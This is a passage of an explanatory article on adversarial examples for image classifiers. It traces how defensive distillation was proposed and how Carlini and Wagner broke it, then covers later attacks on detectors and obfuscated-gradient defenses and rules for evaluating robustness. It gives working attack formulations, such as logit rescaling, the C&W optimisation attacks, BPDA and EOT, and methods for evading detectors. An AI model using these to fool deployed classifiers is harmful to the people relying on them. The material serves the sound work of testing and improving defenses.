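# Carlini and Wagner's break of defensive distillation and what followed for claims of robustness

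## What was defensive distillation, and why did it look secure?

Defensive distillation is a method of training a neural network to be less vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets them wrong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it for image classifiers in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, and reported that it cut the success rate of a strong attack from about 95% to under 0.5%. They presented the work in 2016 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. In July of that year, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified version of the same attack still worked. The defense had looked strong because of how the attacks of the time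 operated.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. In 2013 researchers found that they could change the label by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder but more useful to a criminal. For example, someone who alters the digits on a check wants the machine to read a larger sum.

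Most of this research assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's design and parameters. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider this assumption realistic because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that one made on one model also fools another. An outsider can therefore train a substitute model, make adversarial examples on it and use them against the original.

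Three measures are commonly used to define a "slight" change to an image. L0 distortion is the number of pixels changed, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. They can give very different values for the same change. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1. Turning four pixels from black to white gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 2 and an L-infinity of 1. A network that resists small changes under one measure may therefore do badly under another.

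An attacker decides which pixels to change by using the gradient, a list of derivatives that measure how quickly the network's output changes with each pixel. Training also uses derivatives, but it adjusts the network's parameters to reduce error, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image.

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the error:

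$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the measure of error used in training. The L-infinity distortion is at most $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and his coauthors attributed the method's effectiveness to the nearly linear behavior of neural networks. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the weighted sum by $\epsilon m n$, so hundreds of imperceptible changes add up to a large one. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

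The saliency-map attack, by contrast, changes a few pixels by a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) designed it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* to keep L0 distortion small. For each pair of pixels, it computes $\alpha$, the rate at which brightening both would raise the output for the target label, and $\beta$, the same rate for all the other labels together. It picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ among those with $\alpha$ above zero and $\beta$ below zero, sets both pixels to full brightness, and repeats. It works in pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions, and one pixel can make up for a small shortfall in the other. The attack stops when the network gives the target label or when it has changed a set number of pixels. On MNIST it succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 targeted attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average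 of 32 of the 784 pixels.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

The defense works through the last step of the classifier. Before that step the network has computed logits, raw class scores that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F_i(X) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

In this formula $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and $T$ is the softmax temperature, a number that divides every logit first. Ordinary networks use $T = 1$. Suppose that an image of a 7 produces a logit of 5 for the label "7", 2 for "1" and 1 for "9", and leave the other digits aside. The temperature then makes this difference:

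| Temperature | "7" | "1" | "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 34.1% | 33.1% | 32.8% |

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely label. Their order never changes, so the same logits give the same label at any temperature.

### From distillation to defensive distillation

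Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. A large network, the teacher, may be accurate but need too much computation to run in practice. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer what it had learned to a small network, the student. They observed that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. At temperature 1 these small probabilities are too close to zero to influence training, so they raised the temperature until the teacher's probabilities were soft enough to learn from. They trained the student on these probabilities at the same temperature, then set its temperature back to 1 for use. On MNIST, a large network made 67 test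 errors, and a small one trained in the usual way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities at $T = 20$.

Papernot and colleagues used distillation without compressing the network. The two networks have the same architecture, and the second is meant to resist attack.

1. Train a first network on the images and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
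2. Run this network on the training images, still at $T$, and record the probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same images with the soft labels in place of the correct ones, again at $T$.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Defensive distillation appealed to people who ran classifiers because it required only one extra round of training, left the network's design unchanged, and didn't increase the time needed to classify an image.

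### Why it was supposed to work

The main argument has two premises. The first is that attacks follow gradients, and are easy where the gradient is large because a small change to the image changes the output a lot. The second is that distillation at high temperature makes gradients small. If both hold, the distilled network is a smoother function of its input, and an attacker has to change the image more to get a wrong label.

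The first premise was true of the attacks then in use. For the second, the authors differentiated the softmax. Written in terms of the output probabilities, the derivative of the output for label $i$ with respect to pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial X_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\Big(g_i - \sum_l F_l\, g_l\Big)$$

Here $g_l$ is the rate at which the logit for label $l$ changes with pixel $j$. The authors concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every derivative of the output. This is true when $T$ is large compared with the gaps between the logits, but not in general. With two labels whose logits are 10 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 10 makes the derivative over 400 times larger, because at $T = 1$ the softmax outputs are so close to 0 and 1 that they barely change with the logits.

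A bigger difficulty is that the high temperature applies only during training, while the attacker attacks the network at $T = 1$. Papernot et al. had an intuition that training at high temperature would leave the lower sensitivity "encoded in the weights", where a later change of temperature could not undo it. They added that this needed further formal analysis, and it did, because the derivation holds the logits fixed while the second network is free to learn quite different ones. The defense later failed because of this gap. It had removed the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples, a problem researchers now call gradient masking.

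A second argument for the defense concerned the soft labels. An ordinary label puts all the probability on one digit, even for a badly written 7 that looks like a 1, which trains the network to be overconfident. A soft label of 60% for "7" and 40% for "1" conveys the resemblance and should keep the network from fitting single images too tightly. The defensive distillation paper linked this to a theorem in learning theory, which says that a training method generalizes to new data if it fits its training data and its results barely change when one training example does. The paper acknowledged that this did not prove that distilled networks generalize better. It also noted that an ideally trained second network would reproduce the first, so any benefit had to come from the imperfections of real training. In any case, the theorem applies to new data from the same source as the training data,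 whereas an attacker searches for inputs that cause mistakes.

### The tests

The evidence for the defense was therefore experimental. Papernot and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 70,000 gray-scale digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. They trained a nine-layer network for each. Without the defense, the networks correctly classified 99.51% of the MNIST test images and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. They then ran the saliency-map attack on 100 test images from each set, targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

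An attempt counted as a failure if it needed to change more than 112 features (pixels in MNIST, single color values in CIFAR-10). The limit came from the earlier paper on the attack, for which Papernot and colleagues had shown altered digits to people recruited online. People named the right digit about 90% of the time when at most 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%) had changed, and 71% of the time when more had. The limit therefore makes sense for MNIST, but nobody had run the same check on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

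The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At $T = 100$, the attack on MNIST reached its target in four of 900 attempts. Accuracy fell by at most 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and 1.37 on CIFAR-10, and at some temperatures the CIFAR-10 network improved. At $T = 1$, the second network also learns from the first one's probabilities, yet it is about as easy to attack as an undefended network, so the protection came from the temperature. As a control, the researchers trained an MNIST network on uniformly softened labels, with 0.9 for the correct digit and a small equal value for each of the others, and the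 attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They took this as a sign that the relations between classes in the soft labels mattered. But a high temperature also makes those relations visible to the second network, so it is hard to tell from this evidence which explanation is right.

Distillation shrank the gradients, as the theory required. Across the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the average gradient exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 images without distillation and for 172 with distillation at $T = 100$. It was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with it. The authors reported reductions by factors of up to $10^{30}$ and interpreted them as a sign that the network had become smoother. Such small values might have prompted suspicion, because the experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision for numbers below about $10^{-38}$. A gradient that small also gives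 an attack almost nothing to follow, even if there are adversarial examples nearby.

Their third measurement was robustness, defined as the smallest change that alters the label, averaged over images. Since nobody can search all possible changes, they used the number of features that the saliency-map attack had altered. By this measure, robustness on MNIST rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at $T = 20$, an increase of 790%, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.39% of the features to 2.56% at $T = 50$, an increase of 556%. But 13.79% of the pixels in an MNIST image is 108, just under the attack's limit of 112, so the average probably reflects that limit as much as the network. Also, the number of pixels that one attack needs is only an upper bound on the number that the best attack would need.

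All of this concerned a single attack. The authors acknowledged that other attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, might do better, and in July 2016 two of them tested that method in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016). They attacked the same kind of MNIST network with $\epsilon$ set to 0.3, making one adversarial example from each of the 10,000 test images. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on the undefended network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at $T = 100$. This was further support for the defense, because the fast gradient sign method spreads a small change over the whole image, while the saliency-map attack concentrates a large change in a few pixels. The defense now had good results under two measures of distortion, L0 and L-infinity.

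How much such results show depends on how good the attacks are. Papernot and colleagues wrote that existing attacks were "designed to be approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model", and that an attacker who knew about the defense had no clear way to exploit that knowledge, so they did not expect an arms race. If the attacks had been close to optimal, their failure would have meant that few adversarial examples remained within the limit. But the saliency-map attack is a greedy search that never undoes a change to a pixel, and the fast gradient sign method takes a single step because it was built for speed. Either can miss an adversarial example that exists. By July 2016, Papernot and colleagues had shown only that distilled networks resisted the saliency-map attack on two data sets and the fast gradient sign method on one, and both attacks were older than the defense.

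## How did Carlini and Wagner break it?

In their July 2016 note, Carlini and Wagner started with the saliency-map attack, which distillation had seemed to defeat. Their main change was to divide the logits by the training temperature $T$ before applying the softmax and computing gradients. They also scored pixels by the difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ instead of their product, and searched over single pixels instead of pairs, so each step took hundreds of times less computation. Against a network distilled at $T = 100$, the modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. It also worked at every other temperature they tried between 1 and 100.

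On an undefended network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison wasn't entirely fair, since they had chosen the changes to work against distilled networks. The comparison doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker, but it provides no evidence that distillation helps.

### Why the old attack had failed

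Training rewards confident answers at any temperature, so a network trained at temperature $T$ learns logits about $T$ times larger to make up for their being divided by $T$ before the softmax. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the large logits go into the softmax undivided. Carlini and Wagner measured the effect by summing the absolute values of each image's logits. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

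Suppose a distilled network gives three labels the logits 600, 200 and 100. At $T = 1$ the second label has a probability of about $e^{-400}$, or $10^{-174}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the first label's as exactly 1. The derivative of each softmax output is a multiple of that output, so the second label's gradient is 0. The first label's gradient is also 0, because small changes in the pixels leave its stored probability at 1.

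Dividing the logits by 100 gives 6, 2 and 1, and probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, whose gradients are large enough to use. Since division doesn't change the order of the labels, an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. An attacker can also skip the softmax and use the difference between two logits directly. That difference is 400 before the division and 4 after, and its gradient is usable at either scale because it involves no exponential.

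Papernot and colleagues had designed the saliency-map attack to use logits, but they used softmax outputs when they tested it on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit version fails too, for a different reason. It treats changes in all logits as equally important, so it will pass over a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the logit of a label that has no chance of being predicted by 15. Larger logits make this flaw worse. Neither version failed because adversarial examples were scarce.

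Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, later isolated the role of the temperature by leaving out the first network and its soft labels. They trained a single network at high temperature and then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network matched defensive distillation in accuracy and resistance to attack. The soft labels had apparently contributed nothing, and the protection came from the enlarged logits.

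### The L2 attack

The note repaired one old attack. To find out how much distortion it takes to fool a distilled network, Carlini and Wagner needed attacks that came close to the smallest possible change, and they introduced three in a longer paper the following month. A European security conference rejected the paper, and the reviewers found "no real insights" in it, according to Carlini (2022) in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*. He adds that five years after publication it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference.

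The L2 attack is the basis of the other two. For an image $x$ and a target label $t$, the attacker wants the smallest change $\delta$ that produces the target:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $C$ is the label that the network assigns, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. Gradient descent can't handle the condition on the label, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with a penalty:

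$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$, so $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the largest of the others. In the example above, with the second label as the target, $f$ is 400. $\kappa$ is a confidence margin. When it is 0, $f$ stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest of the others, and from then on the search only minimizes the size of the change. With a larger $\kappa$, $f$ keeps falling until the target's logit is higher than the others by at least $\kappa$.

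To keep the pixels valid, the attack searches over a new variable $w$ for each pixel and sets

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, whatever value the search gives $w$.

The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest value that works, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each round. Since gradient descent can get stuck, they also started from several random points near the image. They rounded the final pixels to the 256 brightness levels of an image file.

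Carlini later judged the attack too complicated. The refinements had each improved it by about 5%, but they made it slow and hard to understand, and he thought plain gradient descent would have worked well enough.

### Why the objective mattered

The choice of $f$ made much more difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on an undefended MNIST network, with random target labels. Attacks using the objectives based on logits found an adversarial example every time. Attacks using three objectives based directly on softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

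They explained this by looking at the path from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises in nearly a straight line along this path, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. For one objective that depends on the softmax, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the search is under way. Ordinary networks therefore mask their gradients a little, and distillation greatly exaggerates the effect.

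The paper's account of this comparison contains some mistakes. It describes cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, as the worst of the seven objectives, but in its results cross-entropy always succeeded, with about 25% more distortion than the logit difference. Carlini has also acknowledged that two of the printed equations are wrong, without saying which. Two are clearly faulty. The first has the wrong sign, so minimizing it would steer away from the target, and the fifth takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. Both objectives worked in the experiments, so the errors are probably in the text and not in the code, and the final attacks use neither objective.

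### The L0 and L-infinity attacks

The number of changed pixels isn't differentiable, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. It first finds an adversarial example with every pixel free to change. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of $f$, and fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value. It repeats these steps until the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example by changing only the remaining pixels. The saliency-map attack instead starts with an empty set of pixels to change and adds to it.

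L-infinity distortion has a gradient, but an unhelpful one. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, only the first counts, so gradient descent reduces the first while the second grows, and then the reverse. Carlini and Wagner replaced the maximum with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimize } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold starts at 1 and falls by a tenth each time the attack gets all the changes below it.

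The old attacks had been far from optimal even on undefended networks, where the new ones succeeded with much smaller changes. For random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the version of the saliency-map attack used against distillation changed 45. On a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the L-infinity attack could make the network assign any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

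### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at $T = 100$, following the original recipe. All three attacks succeeded on every image they tried. Their definition of success placed no limit on the size of the change, though, so the 100% figure means little without the distortion. These are the averages for random target labels:

| Measure | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
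|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

In the original evaluation on MNIST, distillation appeared to increase the number of pixels an attacker must change by 790%. With the better attack, the measured increase was 19%.

They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but the distortion that the L2 attack needed did not depend on the temperature (the correlation was $-0.05$). This is the clearest evidence against the defense, because raising the temperature had seemed to strengthen it but had hindered only the older attack.

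Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 distortion rose by 82% and the L-infinity distortion by 77%. Some of the increase could be due to the search working slightly worse on distilled networks. They did not report a temperature experiment on CIFAR-10, which might have shown whether it was.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) found a similar pattern with a quite different attack. Their paper, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and takes small random steps toward the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Gradient masking can't affect it, because it uses only the final label, not gradients or probabilities. With the same architecture and training code, distillation raised the median squared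 distance from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. The unsquared distances rose by about 8% and 52%. Brendel and colleagues called the distortions "fairly similar" and concluded that distillation did not significantly increase robustness.

Distillation therefore probably made these CIFAR-10 networks somewhat harder to fool. But an L2 distortion of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than three of the 255 brightness steps, compared with about one and a half for the undefended network. Neither change is likely to be visible, so "almost no value" is about right for anyone relying on the defense to stop an attacker.

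### Transfer from an undefended network

Carlini and Wagner broke the defense a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested whether these transferred to the distilled one. An example that barely fools one network may not fool another, so they raised the margin $\kappa$ to produce examples that the first network misclassified with high confidence.

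As a baseline, they trained two undefended networks, each on half of the MNIST training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from the first network to the second rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner recommended this transfer test for any new defense, since it can reveal adversarial examples even when the defense blocks gradients completely.

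Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, who had invented the defense, found the same weakness. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), they assumed an attacker who could see only the labels a network assigned. They trained a substitute model on those labels and ran the fast gradient sign method on it. The resulting examples fooled distilled networks at every temperature tested, although the same method failed when applied directly to those networks. The paper also described "gradient masking" as a general category of defense. They argued that an attacker who can't get the directions in which a model is sensitive from the model itself can discover them by other means.

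### Would a simpler attack have been enough?

Two later papers questioned the common view that defeating distillation took attacks as sophisticated as Carlini and Wagner's. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the fast gradient sign method on networks distilled at $T = 50$. On two of their three data sets, most of the supposed adversarial examples were identical to the original images because the gradients had vanished. A targeted version of the same method, which lowers the error for a chosen wrong label instead of raising it for the correct one, fooled the networks.

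Katzir and Elovici explained the difference with a standard formula. If $L$ is the cross-entropy error, its derivative with respect to the logit for label $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = P_i - y_i$$

where $P_i$ is the network's probability for that label, and $y_i$ is 1 for the label the attacker computes the error against and 0 for the rest. An untargeted attack uses the correct label, to which a distilled network gives a probability of almost 1, so the derivative is almost $1 - 1 = 0$. A targeted attack uses a wrong label with a probability near 0, so the derivative is almost $0 - 1 = -1$, a strong signal.

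Carlini and Wagner, however, had reported that older targeted attacks on the same error failed because their gradients rounded to 0. The disagreement probably comes from the software. A program that differentiates the softmax and the logarithm together gets a gradient of $-1$, but one that first rounds the target's probability to 0 loses the information needed to compute it.

Katzir and Elovici also drew two conclusions that don't hold. The first is that distillation fully protects against untargeted attacks, but the Boundary Attack, which is untargeted in the tests described above, fools distilled networks. The second is that no defense can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn, since training needs the same gradients as the attacks. Their argument rules out hiding the gradients as a defense against targeted attacks, but it doesn't rule out making the network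 more robust, because a network can have usable gradients without having an adversarial example close to every image.

Carlini and Wagner wrote that they didn't know why dividing the logits by $T$ made the other attacks work but not the fast gradient sign method. They cited the July 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel for this failure, but that report finds only that the method fails on distilled networks and never mentions dividing the logits. The method is weak even without distillation, and its targeted form reached random targets only 42% of the time on the undefended MNIST network. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a page on Carlini's website, points out that the gradient right at an image can point in an unhelpful direction even when the network is no more robust. A single-step method cannot correct its course, which may explain the failure.

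### The revised defense

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted both breaks in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledging that the original method masked gradients and that transferred examples could evade it. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network labels each training image 20 times with a random selection of its neurons switched off, and the variation in its logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an additional "outlier" label. In training, the higher the uncertainty for an image, the more of its probability goes to the outlier label, and the rest goes to the correct one. The second network should then learn to reject unfamiliar inputs instead of giving them an ordinary label. A further term in the training error is meant to counter small changes like those the Carlini-Wagner attack produces.

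They tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. Accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defense, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of normal images. It rejected or correctly labeled a large share of the examples from the two older attacks when their L2 distortion was below 4. Transferred examples did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests the new version relies less on masking. But an optimization attack modeled on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade it when $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5. No one appears to have published an independent test of the revised defense.

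## Did the defenses that came next hold up?

Most did not hold up. In three studies between 2017 and 2020, Carlini and his co-authors re-tested 32 published defenses, nearly all of them for image classifiers. Only two were as robust as claimed. Both were forms of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it.

### Ten detectors

Since nobody could get networks to classify adversarial examples reliably, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose this, and considered three attackers. One doesn't know that the detector exists, and another knows everything about it. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but not its parameters, so has to attack a substitute and hope that the same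 examples fool the original.

The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, which ignores the detector, showed that six of the ten detection methods were much weaker than reported. Attacks tailored to each detector then defeated all ten. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

One of the ten was a second network trained to tell normal images from adversarial ones. On MNIST it caught 98% of the examples made by an attacker who didn't know about it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh label, "adversarial", which scores highest whenever the detector flags an image. They made this function nearly linear to keep its gradients usable, which was also why they had earlier used logits instead of softmax outputs. Their usual L2 attack on the function succeeded every time, with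 an average distortion of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. The detector had learned to recognize the examples that existing attacks produced, but an attacker who knew this could produce different ones.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the distortion limits set in the original papers.

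They distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients and had a remedy for each. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense to get the network's output, but swaps in a smooth approximation of the awkward step to compute the gradient. If the defense is a filter $g$ that changes the image only slightly, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing:

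$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each gradient is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors average out well enough to find an adversarial example.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices, such as resizing and padding the image by random amounts. A gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random choices $t$:

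$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

The inventors of random resizing had dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and cut the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output back in, so that the derivatives multiply until they are too small or too large to use. Defense-GAN, for example, searches step by step for the image closest to the input that a generative network can produce, and classifies that image instead. An attacker can avoid differentiating through this loop by reparameterization, which means writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ yields only images that the search would leave unchanged, and looking for a suitable $z$. This would defeat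 Defense-GAN entirely if its search were perfect, but the search altered even images that it should have left unchanged, so the researchers fell back on BPDA and succeeded only 45% of the time.

| What the defense does | Gradients | Data set | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes pixels as ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
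| Flags images at unusual distances from their neighbors | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Moves the image toward a more probable one (PixelDefend) | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Substitutes a generated image (Defense-GAN) | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
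| Adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Adversarial training with examples from an earlier network | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The distortion limits differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Some researchers had also combined their defense with adversarial training, which could leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. The new attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

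### Rules for testing a defense

Several researchers who had built or broken defenses, including Papernot, set out what a convincing test requires in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The paper begins with the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Specifying these replaces a claim too vague to refute, such as "our network is robust", with one that others can check, such as 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker who changes no pixel by more than 0.031.

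Tests of a defense should assume that the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, since the nineteenth century. Defenders may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but only if they can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

The central requirement for testing a defense is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defense. A static evaluation instead uses a fixed set of attacks designed without that defense in mind. Researchers tuned those attacks on older defenses, so if they fail against a new one, they may only need adjusting. Carlini and colleagues thought static evaluations were of "very limited utility".

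They also recommended sanity checks that can expose a faulty attack:

- An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step.
- A larger distortion limit should raise the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal.
- With unlimited distortion, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the image altogether.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't, including random noise.

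Defensive distillation would have failed the last check, since transferred examples fooled distilled networks that the fast gradient sign method could not fool directly.

Another rule is to count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose that two attacks each fool a network on half of the test images, but on different halves. The network's accuracy under either attack alone is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image, so the right figure is 0%.

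Carlini and colleagues warned against following their checklist mechanically. They wrote that a useless defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defenses did not satisfy all of them.

### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

Testing improved. Almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. To see whether the defenses had improved too, they chose thirteen from three leading conferences, one for each distinct idea, and reported every result. Using only known techniques, they found that all thirteen were weaker than claimed and that most were no better than an undefended or baseline model.

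One of the thirteen, a 2019 defense by Verma and Swami, is based on error-correcting codes. It trains many networks, each on a different yes-or-no question, such as whether the image belongs to a randomly chosen half of the classes. Each class has its own pattern of answers, and the defense picks the class whose pattern is closest to the networks' outputs. Because the networks learn different tasks, an adversarial example that fools one should not fool the others.

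The authors reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distortion of 0.031. They also plotted accuracy against distortion, as the rules recommend, and took the steep fall in the curve as evidence that they weren't masking gradients. But accuracy was still near 40% at a distortion of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image a uniform medium gray. No classifier can do better than guess on such images, which with ten classes means about 10% accuracy, so the graph showed that the attack was failing.

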